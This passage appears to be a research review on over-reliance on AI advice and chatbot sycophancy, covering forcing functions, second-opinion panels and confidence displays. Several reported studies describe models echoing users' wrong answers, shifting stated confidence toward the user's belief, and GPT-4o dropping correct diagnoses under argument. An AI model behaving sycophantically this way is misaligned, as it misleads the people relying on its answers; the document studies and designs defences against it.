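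The table shows what participants did on the questions where the AI was wrong.

| | Explanation baselines | Forcing functions | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Removed the wrong ingredient the AI suggested | 64% | 48% | Not applicable |
| Removed a different wrong ingredient | 27% | 26% | Not reported separately |
| Got the whole replacement right | 3% | 9% | 18% |
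| Followed the AI on the whole replacement | 30% | 26% | Not applicable |

When people chose what to remove, cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%. It also more than tripled the share who chose correctly, but they still did much worse than people who had never seen the AI's advice. Forcing reversed a little under half of the drop in performance caused by the bad advice. For the whole replacement, over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

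The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether committing to an answer works better than waiting or having to request advice. They may also have worked for different reasons. Participants in the on-demand version could avoid bad advice by never clicking the button, which would reduce over-reliance without any extra thought. The update version lets people notice when the AI disagrees with them.

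### The cost of forcing when the AI is right

Across all the questions, participants removed the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing functions and 56% with the explanation baselines. Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong but made almost no difference overall, it must have hurt somewhat when the AI was right. Based on a rough calculation from these averages, accuracy when the AI was right was about 72% with the baselines and 67% with forcing.

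That five-point loss may be noise, but if it is real, forcing improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. With a more reliable AI, forcing would cause more errors through under-reliance than it prevents by reducing over-reliance, which would be worthwhile only if the prevented errors were much more serious. A 2026 essay in *JAMA*, as reported by Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, it also outperforms the two working together.

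Buçinca and colleagues also report a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. The evidence is mostly correlational: when the AI was wrong, people performed best with the versions they trusted and preferred least. Participants rated the forcing functions as more complex than the baselines (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), but average trust and preference did not differ significantly. They found the task hardest with no AI.

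### Who benefits from forcing

Need for Cognition is a personality trait: how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split participants at the median. When participants chose what to remove, forcing reduced over-reliance from 77% to 57% among high scorers. The drop among low scorers, from 50% to 37%, was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, forcing also significantly increased the share of whole replacements that high scorers got right, from 2% to 11%. The increase among low scorers, from 3% to 6%, was not significant.

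Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing functions could widen the gap between high and low scorers. The concern is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. On the simpler measure of removing the right ingredient, both groups improved significantly and by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. The paper also analyzes each group separately, and a significant result in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ.

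High scorers, who benefited most from forcing functions, trusted the AI less when they had them and preferred those versions less. Low scorers' ratings did not change significantly. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that low scorers, who enjoy thinking less, might benefit from stricter forcing and still accept it.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Unlike the meal task, the essays, summaries and reports that people often ask chatbots for have no single right answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on this kind of work with 214 participants, who each completed five writing tasks. For each task, participants saw a plan from GPT-4o and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, did the exercise assigned to their group, then rated the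 work again and wrote feedback.

Ghosh and colleagues compared four groups. The first had to choose a step in the AI's plan and identify the assumptions behind including it. The second had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. The third did both exercises, and a control group only clicked a button to proceed. The researchers counted participants as over-relying when they accepted work containing a planted error.

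Over-reliance was lowest in the group that examined assumptions and highest in the group that considered what-if questions, and these were the only two groups that differed statistically significantly. Over-reliance was not significantly lower in the assumptions group than in the control group, so the experiment doesn't establish that any exercise was better than none. It does suggest that a poorly chosen exercise can fail to reduce over-reliance.

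Ghosh and colleagues think looking for assumptions suits plans because each step already contains some, while a what-if question makes people imagine a different outcome and trace its effects through every later step. In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant had skimmed a draft without knowing how to check it. The assumptions exercise led this person back to a step where the AI appeared to have assumed access to information that the task didn't provide. Another participant complained that the what-if exercise interrupted their thinking.

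Participants who did both exercises rated the experience as significantly more helpful than either of the other exercise groups did, but they did not rely on the AI significantly less. They also found the combination more mentally demanding than the assumptions exercise alone. As with the SLOW checklist, how helpful people found the intervention was a poor guide to whether it had helped them.

The analysis also has a problem. Ghosh and colleagues ran a second model that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, and it reversed the ranking. The assumptions group had the lowest accuracy, at 33%, and the what-if group the highest, at 58%. In the same model, people did better on tasks with planted errors, although they did worse in the raw results. These two reversals suggest that the model may have counted wrong answers as right, in which case it would support the original ranking.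 Until this is resolved, the advantage of the assumptions exercise is promising but unconfirmed.

The three forcing functions in Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment had participants click a button, answer first or wait. None made them consider why the AI might be wrong, though Ghosh and colleagues also say that Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance that way. The experiment is therefore evidence for those three devices, not for prompts that ask users to criticize an answer.

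### Alert fatigue

The meal experiment took about 15 minutes and the writing experiment about an hour, so neither can show whether people would still engage with a forcing function after seeing it every day for a month. In the writing experiment, participants examined the assumptions behind more steps than they had to, which suggests they took the exercise seriously. But they were paid, and good feedback could earn them a bonus.

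Prescribing software in hospitals interrupts doctors with warnings about allergies and drug interactions. Doctors override many of these warnings, often because they don't matter for the patient in question. Longer use can lead to alert fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention to warnings after seeing too many, especially false ones. A doctor who has learned to dismiss warnings may also dismiss one that matters.

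The Epic Sepsis Model shows that warnings can be of little use. The software alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it before anyone had independently evaluated it. Sánchez describes a later evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays, in which about 88% of the alerts were false and the software missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. The evaluation didn't measure how staff responded to the alerts, but a busy nurse might understandably stop responding when so many are false.

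A chatbot that interrupted users before every answer would have the same problem, because most of the answers would be good and users would learn to click past the interruptions. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using the strongest forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision, taking into account how uncertain the AI is and how much the user enjoys thinking. That would reduce alert fatigue, but the system would have to predict when its advice is likely to mislead someone. The sepsis software performed poorly at a similar task, predicting which patients were in danger.

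## Alternative answers and independent second opinions

In commit-first designs, such as the "update" version of Buçinca and colleagues' meal task, users answer before they see the chatbot's answer. Both these designs and panels of alternative answers work by letting users compare answers, so they are less useful if the answers have influenced one another.

### How copying weakens a comparison

For example, suppose a user gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time and a model gets it right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Both are right 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.8) and both are wrong 8% of the time (0.4 × 0.2), so when they agree, their answer is right in 48 cases out of 56, or 86%. Now suppose the model copies the user's answer in 60% of cases and answers independently in the rest.

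| | Independent model | Model that copies in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a shared answer is right | 86% | 67% |
| Share of the user's mistakes that the model contradicts | 80% | 32% |
| Share of the user's correct answers that the model contradicts | 20% | 8% |

When the copying model agrees with the user, their shared answer is only slightly more likely to be right than the user's answer alone, which is right 60% of the time. The model also fails to challenge about two-thirds of the user's mistakes. Having users commit to an answer first can therefore backfire when the interface passes that answer to the model.

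A panel can make things worse because the user sees four matching answers, their own included, whether or not the models are independent. If three independent models, each right 80% of the time, all agreed with this user, the shared answer would be right 99% of the time. If the three answers instead came from one model that copies the user on the same questions and makes the same mistakes each time, the shared answer would be right only 67% of the time, the same as if the model had agreed once.

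A useful panel needs answers that the user has not influenced. It also helps if the answers are independent of each other, but this is harder to arrange because separate calls to one model share the errors that model has learned.

### When the model receives the user's first answer

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied a commit-first design with 60 people with little chatbot experience. In each of four imaginary survival scenarios, participants ranked a set of items, discussed the problem with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final ranking. The researchers scored the rankings against experts' rankings from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the top places.

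Participants who started with worse rankings got worse advice. The average first ranking contained 2.2 items that the experts had not chosen, and each extra wrong item predicted about a quarter of an extra wrong item in the chatbot's recommendations. Advice that repeated all of a participant's wrong items scored 0.39 lower than advice that repeated none, after adjusting for how much the two rankings overlapped overall, and the participant's final ranking scored 0.09 lower.

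Copying would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove copying. Every participant could discuss their ranking with the chatbot, so there was no comparison group in which the chatbot answered without it. A person and a chatbot might also pick the same wrong item independently because it sounds useful. Koyuturk and colleagues add that a model may repeat a user's words because words already in a conversation are more likely to recur, rather than because of any tendency to please. Keeping the ranking out of the conversation would prevent both kinds of repetition, so this last distinction matters little to a designer.

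Between the second and third tasks, all participants watched a video warning them about sycophancy. Then 28 of them learned general techniques for writing prompts, and the other 32 learned techniques aimed at sycophancy, such as leaving out their own assumptions and asking for criticism. The targeted training did not detectably reduce the share of wrong items that the chatbot repeated, but it cut the odds that the chatbot would put a wrong item at exactly the rank the participant had given it by about three quarters. Final rankings were no better. Teaching people to withhold their opinions seems to be a weak substitute for building that step into the interface.

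A medical trial comes closer to isolating the effect. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American physicians diagnose written cases with a customized GPT-4. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted in the case and read the AI's analysis before writing their own. The 43 in the clinician-first group wrote their answers first, then pasted them in with the case. The researchers instructed the AI to analyze each case independently, then set out where it and the physician agreed and disagreed.

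Physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they answered before the AI and 85% when they answered after it. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, although the AI-first group scored 8.9% higher on the part of the score covering the final diagnosis and next steps.

Everett and colleagues then compared the lists of diagnoses in 58 of the cases. The AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. Recommended next steps overlapped completely in 52% of physician-first cases and 24% of AI-first cases. Physicians in the AI-first group could have borrowed from the AI's list, which would have narrowed these gaps. The sample was small and the researchers decided on the comparison after the trial, but the result suggests that telling an AI to ignore the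 user's answer doesn't reliably work.

At least 96% of physicians in each group agreed that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own list of diagnoses. For those who gave their diagnoses before the AI did, some of that confidence may have come from the AI repeating their own ideas back to them.

The trial changed both when the physicians formed a view and whether the AI received it, which are separate design choices. An interface could have physicians write their answers first and withhold them from the AI until it has finished its own. Neither side could then influence the other, so the comparison would be between two independent opinions. Everett and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

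Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how clinician input affects models' recommendations, without having physicians use the models. They gave 61 published hospital cases to eight models in 21 configurations. Each configuration received every case alone, then with an expert's reasoning, and then with reasoning that omitted the correct diagnosis. The instructions again told the models to do their own analysis.

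On average, the misleading reasoning made models 5.4 percentage points less likely to list the correct diagnosis, but the effect varied widely. GPT-4o, released in 2024, lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro on its highest reasoning setting lost nothing. The expert's reasoning helped every model, by 20.4 points on average, but it contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could improve by repeating it.

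Lopez and colleagues recommend that physicians who use a very compliant model get its opinion before giving their own. They also found a partial remedy for when the model has already seen the user's view. Adding a statement of doubt, such as "I am not confident in my reasoning", recovered the lost correct diagnoses in all three models they tested, without reducing the benefit of good reasoning. An interface could add such a line automatically, though confident users might object to having doubts attributed to them.

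### Evidence chosen without regard to the user's guess

In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, the hidden rule was that all three numbers are even. Participants also rated how likely each guess was to be correct, from 0 to 100. The five versions of the chatbot chose sequences in different ways, but every sequence was supposed to fit the rule. The table includes the average change in confidence from the first round to the third.

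| Chatbot | How it chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | To break the guess, such as 2-8-14 for "goes up by two" | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | No instructions on sequences, but instructions to validate the participant's thinking | 11.8% | Plotted without a figure |
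| Confirming | To fit the guess, such as 8-10-12 | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The share of participants who found the rule was 23.6 percentage points higher with the random chatbot than with the default one (95% confidence interval from about 13 to 34), but seven in ten participants with random sequences still failed to find it. The random sequences were much better at lowering people's confidence in a wrong guess than at leading them to the right one. Losing that confidence is still a large improvement for someone who is wrong and sure of it, though they are unlikely to experience it as an improvement.

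The disconfirming chatbot probably did worse because it contradicted only the hypothesis the participant had stated. The sequence 2-8-14 refutes "goes up by two" but is consistent with "even numbers going up". A random sequence can also go down, which contradicts an assumption the participant never thought to state. If the same holds for real questions, an answer written without knowing the user's opinion could be more informative than one written to oppose it.

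In the random group, 16.1% of participants left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. If those who left were the most confused, the 29.5% success rate is too high, but it would still be about 25% even if all of them had failed.

The other problem is more serious for interface designers. Batista and Griffiths knew the rule and drew the random sequences from it, whereas a chatbot that answers without the user's opinion draws on its training, which may be wrong. The random condition is therefore a best case for what withholding an opinion could achieve.

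### Sources and contradictions within one answer

Users can also check an answer against its sources or by questioning the same chatbot again. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. Participants then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. They kept the same final answer in 44 of 47 attempts. Their confidence rose in 19 attempts and fell in 8, and one reason they gave for feeling surer was that ChatGPT had repeated itself, although repetition by the same chatbot provides very little independent confirmation.

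In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers. For each question, they saw a prepared response from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Kim and colleagues varied whether the response included an explanation and whether it linked to sources. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
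|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources on their own increased agreement with correct answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, which is what appropriate reliance requires. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the protection against wrong answers.

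Participants agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones when they saw the answer alone. Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to be the ones people would have guessed anyway. This makes the experiment more relevant to sycophancy than most research on over-reliance, though only by accident, since Theta did not adapt its answers to participants and the researchers did not ask participants for their own answers first.

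To obtain the sources, the researchers asked a search-based chatbot why the wrong answer was correct. The explanations argued for the wrong answer, but the links led to real pages that were mostly accurate. At least for trivia, the leading question biased the explanations but not the sources. On a disputed subject, however, a search for support will usually find some, and a sycophantic chatbot could link only to pages that support the user's view.

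Of the 308 participants, 189 opened no sources. When Theta was wrong and provided sources, those who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. People who open sources may already be more careful, so the links may explain only part of the difference.

Three of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, and there were only three, so something else about those questions could explain the difference.

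### Second opinions and answers side by side

A second opinion can be independent without being useful. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with the help of an AI model. In the first, with 428 participants, some also saw another person's judgment. These participants followed the AI less often when it was wrong, but also rejected it more often when it was right. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, and decisions took longer.

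The second experiment, with 516 participants, had similar results whether the label attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI. Much of the trouble came from second opinions that contradicted the AI when it was correct.

In the third experiment, some of the 336 participants could request a second opinion. Those who did so at least once relied less on wrong advice without rejecting good advice more often, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. The people who most need protection from sycophancy are unlikely to request second opinions, just as they are unlikely to switch on optional friction.

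A second opinion could have a better balance of benefits and drawbacks when the chatbot is sycophantic. In the earlier illustration, the copying model is right only 68% of the time overall, against 80% for an independent second opinion, so more of their disagreements would expose a mistake by the chatbot. Lu and colleagues' experiments can't confirm this, because their AI's errors were unrelated to what participants thought.

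Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested something close to a panel. They asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car in three separate calls, one with photographs, one with technical specifications and one with both. Some participants saw only the verdict based on both, while others saw all three verdicts. The researchers chose the cars so that the verdict based on both was right 75% of the time, whether or not the other two agreed.

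Participants who saw all three verdicts accepted correct advice more often (74.7% against 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). Their accuracy was 2.2 points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The extra verdicts changed behavior when they matched but had no detectable effect when they conflicted, which is when people ought to look harder.

This is understandable, since agreement between two assessments usually is a good sign, and participants had little way of knowing that the researchers had picked cars for which it was not. But people using a sycophantic chatbot also don't know how much its agreement should count. Mishra and colleagues also cite an experiment by Tsuchiya and Baba on panels of AI advisers, in which unanimity caused over-reliance and wide disagreement made people hesitate.

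A system could also combine the answers before anyone sees them. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. The models had repeated an average of 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps that the misleading clinician proposed, and this filter reduced that to 5.3%. But it also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps that came from the expert's reasoning.

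GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps after filtering by majority vote across 20 runs. All the runs had received the same bad reasoning, and a majority vote removes steps that the model copies occasionally but keeps those it copies nearly every time.

### A panel that could work

These findings suggest a design in which the interface, and not the user, protects the independence of the answers:

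1. The user writes down an answer and how sure they are. The interface stores both and sends neither to any model.
2. The interface rewrites the question in neutral words. "Films are getting longer, aren't they?" becomes "How has the average length of films changed since 1980?"
3. It sends the neutral question to two or more models in fresh conversations, without the chat history or any stored information about the user.
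4. It displays the results next to the original chatbot's reply, marks where they conflict, and tells the user which answers were produced without their opinion.
5. The independent answers stay on the screen, unchanged, while the conversation continues.

The evidence is strongest for withholding the user's opinion from the model. Everett et al. and Lopez et al. both found that models produce different content when they haven't seen it, and some models criticize a delusion only in a fresh conversation. These studies did not measure whether people who use a sycophantic chatbot correct their beliefs after reading an answer produced this way.

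Neutral rewriting is untested here and may be the hardest step. A language model doing the rewriting may preserve the slant it is supposed to remove. Some opinions can't be separated from the question. A person describing a quarrel has already chosen which facts to mention, so deleting "I think I was right" still leaves a story that favors them. Several models could then endorse the same one-sided account, making it look better supported than a single chatbot could. For such questions, the interface should at least point out that every answer depends on the user's version of events.

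Using different models should reduce shared mistakes, but their training data overlaps, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Three matching answers therefore deserve less confidence than the 99% in the illustration, and users can't tell the right figure from the answers alone.

How the interface displays the verdicts also matters. Participants in the car experiment ignored disagreement shown without explanation, and Mishra and colleagues suggest explaining the conflict and what it implies about the system's reliability. They also suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, which would avoid the persuasive effect of agreement. Neither proposal has been tested separately. With the second, users may learn that no panel means no conflict and take its absence as approval. The interface, rather than the AI, should also build the comparison. In Everett and colleagues'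 trial, the AI was instructed to display the comparison but left it out in 10% of the clinician-first cases.

Keeping the independent answers fixed guards against later persuasion. When Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician argue for a plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct one 97% of the time. Versions of GPT-5 with reasoning enabled did so only 6 to 7% of the time, but they also accepted a valid correction in only about 27% of cases. A fixed answer at least lets the user see that the chatbot has changed its position since they began arguing, though it is unknown whether users would notice or care.

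Even a perfect version of this panel would sometimes mislead users. In the illustration, the user answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. An independent model contradicts 32 of the wrong answers, but also 12 of the 60 correct ones. Users would need some way to decide between the conflicting answers, such as a source to open, but participants in Kim and colleagues' study mostly didn't open the sources.

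Researchers could start with a fairly simple experiment. They would ask people for an answer, then randomly assign them to a chatbot that receives their answer, one that doesn't, or one that doesn't and has a label explaining this. They would have to measure people's confidence in wrong answers as well as whether they change their minds.

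## Confidence displays

When two answers conflict, a user needs a reason to prefer one. An accurate percentage showing how likely each answer is to be right would help. Buçinca and colleagues used such a display only as a baseline in their meal task, but later experiments have tested confidence displays directly, with mostly discouraging results. A sycophantic chatbot adds another problem, because the percentage may depend on what the user has said.

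### Where the percentage comes from

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, sort the methods for estimating a language model's confidence into three families.

Some confidence displays use token probabilities. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software can record the probability of each token in the answer and treat a low one as a sign of doubt. But this measures how predictable the wording was. A correct answer may include a low-probability token because the probability was split between "car" and "automobile", and a popular misconception may be made up of high-probability tokens.

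Another method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This is easy and works with any chatbot, but the number is generated text like the rest of the answer. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which stated confidence matched token probabilities only imperfectly.

The remaining family of methods measures how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. If it gives the same answer in 18 runs out of 20, the display might show 90%. A model that has learned a mistake can repeat it consistently, so a wrong answer can also get a high percentage.

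None of these raw signals is yet a probability of being right. A common way to convert them is Platt scaling, which Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, write as:

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *αZ* + *β*

Here *Z* is the raw signal and *P* is the estimated probability that the answer is right. Engineers choose *α* and *β* to fit a sample of answers they have already marked as right or wrong. The percentage therefore depends on that sample, including how the users in it behaved.

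### Calibration

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. If a chatbot marks 100 answers as 80% certain and 80 of them are right, the figure is calibrated. If only 60 are right, the chatbot is overconfident.

A calibrated confidence figure can still be useless. A chatbot that is right on 70 questions out of 100 and displays 70% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its users can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones. A second chatbot, also right on 70 questions, displays 90% on 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% on the other 40, of which 16 are right. It is equally well calibrated, and its users know which answers to check. The Brier score captures this difference by averaging the squared gap between the displayed probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and the first chatbot scores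 0.21 and the second 0.15.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that language models seldom expressed uncertainty unprompted. When they were prompted to express their confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a possible cause identified in the paper may persist, which is that people were biased against text expressing uncertainty in the preference data used for training. The same kind of data encourages sycophancy.

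### "I'm not sure, but..."

The simplest confidence display is a phrase in the answer itself. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. All of them could search the web, and most also had help from an AI search engine that was wrong on half of the questions. For some participants, half of the engine's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For others, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

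| Group | Gave the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedging | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedging | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedging | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person version differed significantly from the unhedged one. It also made people less willing to use the system again.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. In an exploratory analysis of the first-person group, hedging raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. If those estimates hold, random hedging improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about a quarter of the time. Placing hedges mostly on wrong answers would work better, but that requires a good estimate of uncertainty.

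### Scores for answers, steps and words

A single answer can combine a well-known fact with a guess, so it seems sensible to show where the doubt lies. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 people, 48 in each of four groups. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with prepared responses from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong, and could open links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one of these displays:

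- a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, which the model had supplied;
- a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score;
- red shading on individual words, which was darker where the token probability was lower.

| Display | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
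| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Shading individual words significantly raised overall agreement with the AI, from 67.4% to 73.0%. Perhaps people assumed the unshaded words were reliable. Scores for the whole answer or for each step left agreement about the same but lowered people's confidence in their own answers. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

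The diagram also discouraged people from checking elsewhere. Participants clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people examined the AI's account of its uncertainty instead of checking outside sources. That would be a serious drawback with a sycophantic chatbot, since an outside source is one of the few things the user's opinion hasn't influenced.

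Villavicencio and colleagues partly blame the poor accuracy on overconfident estimates. But the bar displayed uncertainty of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42% on the four wrong answers, and 21% and 7% on two of the right ones. Taken literally, 87% uncertainty on a yes-or-no question is a reason to choose the opposite answer. Participants apparently did not use the figures that way, and some complained that they didn't know how the system had produced them.

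The experiment can't isolate the effect of detail because each display used a different method and visual design. Participants were also already skeptical, and even without a display, many said they checked the answers because AI makes mistakes.

### Less reliance without better reliance

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared uncertainty highlighting with two other devices. They recruited 400 people for two logic questions from the American law school admission test and two tasks estimating the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. Participants answered each question, saw prepared advice from GPT-4o that was randomly good or bad, and answered again.

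A control group saw the advice as GPT-4o had written it. A second group saw it with a disclaimer to verify the information, and a third saw it with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. The last group got an argument or calculation without the answer, which they had to work out themselves.

Bo and colleagues measured how often people took advice that would have improved their answer, and how often they kept their own answer when the advice would not have helped. They divided the rate of following helpful advice by the rate of following unhelpful advice. A ratio of 1 means people follow both equally often, and a higher ratio means they are better at telling helpful advice from unhelpful advice. In the jar task, people count as following the advice if they moved more than halfway toward it. Asterisks in the table mark significant differences from the control group.

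| Task and version | Took helpful advice | Rejected unhelpful advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: control | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Logic: disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62* |
| Logic: highlighting | 52% | 62%* | 1.35 |
| Logic: answer withheld | 58% | 63%* | 1.54 |
| Jar: control | 80% | 39% | 1.32 |
| Jar: disclaimer | 74% | 47% | 1.38 |
| Jar: highlighting | 80% | 42% | 1.37 |
| Jar: answer withheld | 45% | 55%* | 1.01 |

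The logic results for highlighting show that over-reliance can fall without appropriate reliance improving much. People followed unhelpful advice 38% of the time instead of 56%, but they also followed helpful advice less often. If half of the advice is helpful, the share of correct decisions rises only from 55% to 57%. If 80% is helpful, it falls from 62% to 54%. The drop in following helpful advice was not statistically significant, so the true decline in correct decisions could be smaller. Any device that makes people generally warier can produce this pattern. People who ignored the AI completely would never over-rely on it, but they would also never benefit from it.

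Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, and only on the logic questions. This is modest evidence, given that there were two questions and several comparisons. People took much longer when the answer was withheld, and in the jar task many seem to have decided that the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

On the logic questions, participants' confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one. Highlighting was the only version in which this difference was significant by itself. Participants also rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than advice in the control version.

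Bo and colleagues excluded from their analysis the 13% of logic trials in which the advice matched the participant's first answer, since reliance can't be measured in those cases. Those trials matter most for sycophancy, because a chatbot that usually repeats what its user thinks would match the user's first answer in most trials.

Even when a display lowers people's trust in an AI, they may rely on it just as much. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) gave 26 researchers an interface that matched each claim in an AI's answer to evidence in the source papers and marked unsupported claims. Participants trusted the AI less than with ordinary citations, but they relied on its text just as much when editing, when they were short of time and checking took a lot of effort.

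### When the user has already given an opinion

The confidence in a chatbot's wording shifts with the user's opinion, though much more in some models than in others. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, wrote prompts about 349 factual claims, varying how strongly the user seemed to believe each one and screening out prompts that introduced new evidence. Other language models estimated the confidence expressed in each prompt and reply. The resulting score is 0 if the reply's confidence doesn't follow the user's, and 100 if it moves just as far in log-odds.

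Among the flagship models of August 2026, scores in ordinary conversation ranged from +1 for Claude Fable 5 to +28 for GLM-5.2. At +28, if the model would otherwise be evenly divided on a claim, an increase in the user's apparent belief from 20% to 80% raises the reply's confidence from about 40% to 60%. Scores were higher, from +17 to +70, when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted. At +70, the same change in the user's belief would raise the reply's confidence from about 28% to 72%.

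Those figures describe the confidence a reader would infer from the text, which may differ from a percentage on a display. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, tested something closer to a display. They had three models answer 12,165 questions with "yes", "no" or "uncertain", then repeated each question with a statement of what the user believed. When that belief was wrong, DeepSeek without its reasoning mode changed 12.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones and another 18.4% to "uncertain". With reasoning enabled, Qwen changed 56.1% of its "uncertain" answers to the user's wrong answer, and Doubao changed 39.8%. A warning based on the model's uncertainty would have disappeared in those cases, when the user needed it, and appeared needlessly on some questions the model had first answered correctly.

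Sicilia and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. When they tested four older models on predicting how conversations would turn out, wrong suggestions from a user reduced accuracy by 21 to 45 percentage points. Yet the uncertainty estimates usually had better Brier scores after a suggestion. Part of this improvement may result from the drop in accuracy itself. If wrong suggestions cut a model's accuracy from 50% to 10%, a display that always shows the average accuracy improves its Brier score from 0.25 to 0.09 without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Sicilia and colleagues also refitted the estimates for each rate of user error, a rate that a company running a chatbot wouldn't normally know.

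On factual questions, the standard estimates explained only 2 to 6% of the variation in whether answers were right. Sicilia and colleagues raised this to between 5 and 13% by adding terms to the Platt formula that indicate whether the user had made a suggestion. So a display can partly correct for sycophancy if its designers account for the user's behavior.

Training might also damage calibration directly, but the evidence is weak. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), training a model to be sycophantic increased its average gap between confidence and accuracy by only 0.006, which was not statistically significant.

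### Why the display can repeat the bias

All three ways of estimating confidence normally use the whole conversation, including the user's opinion. Suppose a model answers "no" in 9 of 20 runs when given only the question, and in 18 of 20 after the user says they are sure the answer is no. A display based on repeated answers would rise from 45% to 90%. The user has provided no new evidence, but the higher number would seem to confirm their view. Token probabilities and stated confidence can shift for the same reason.

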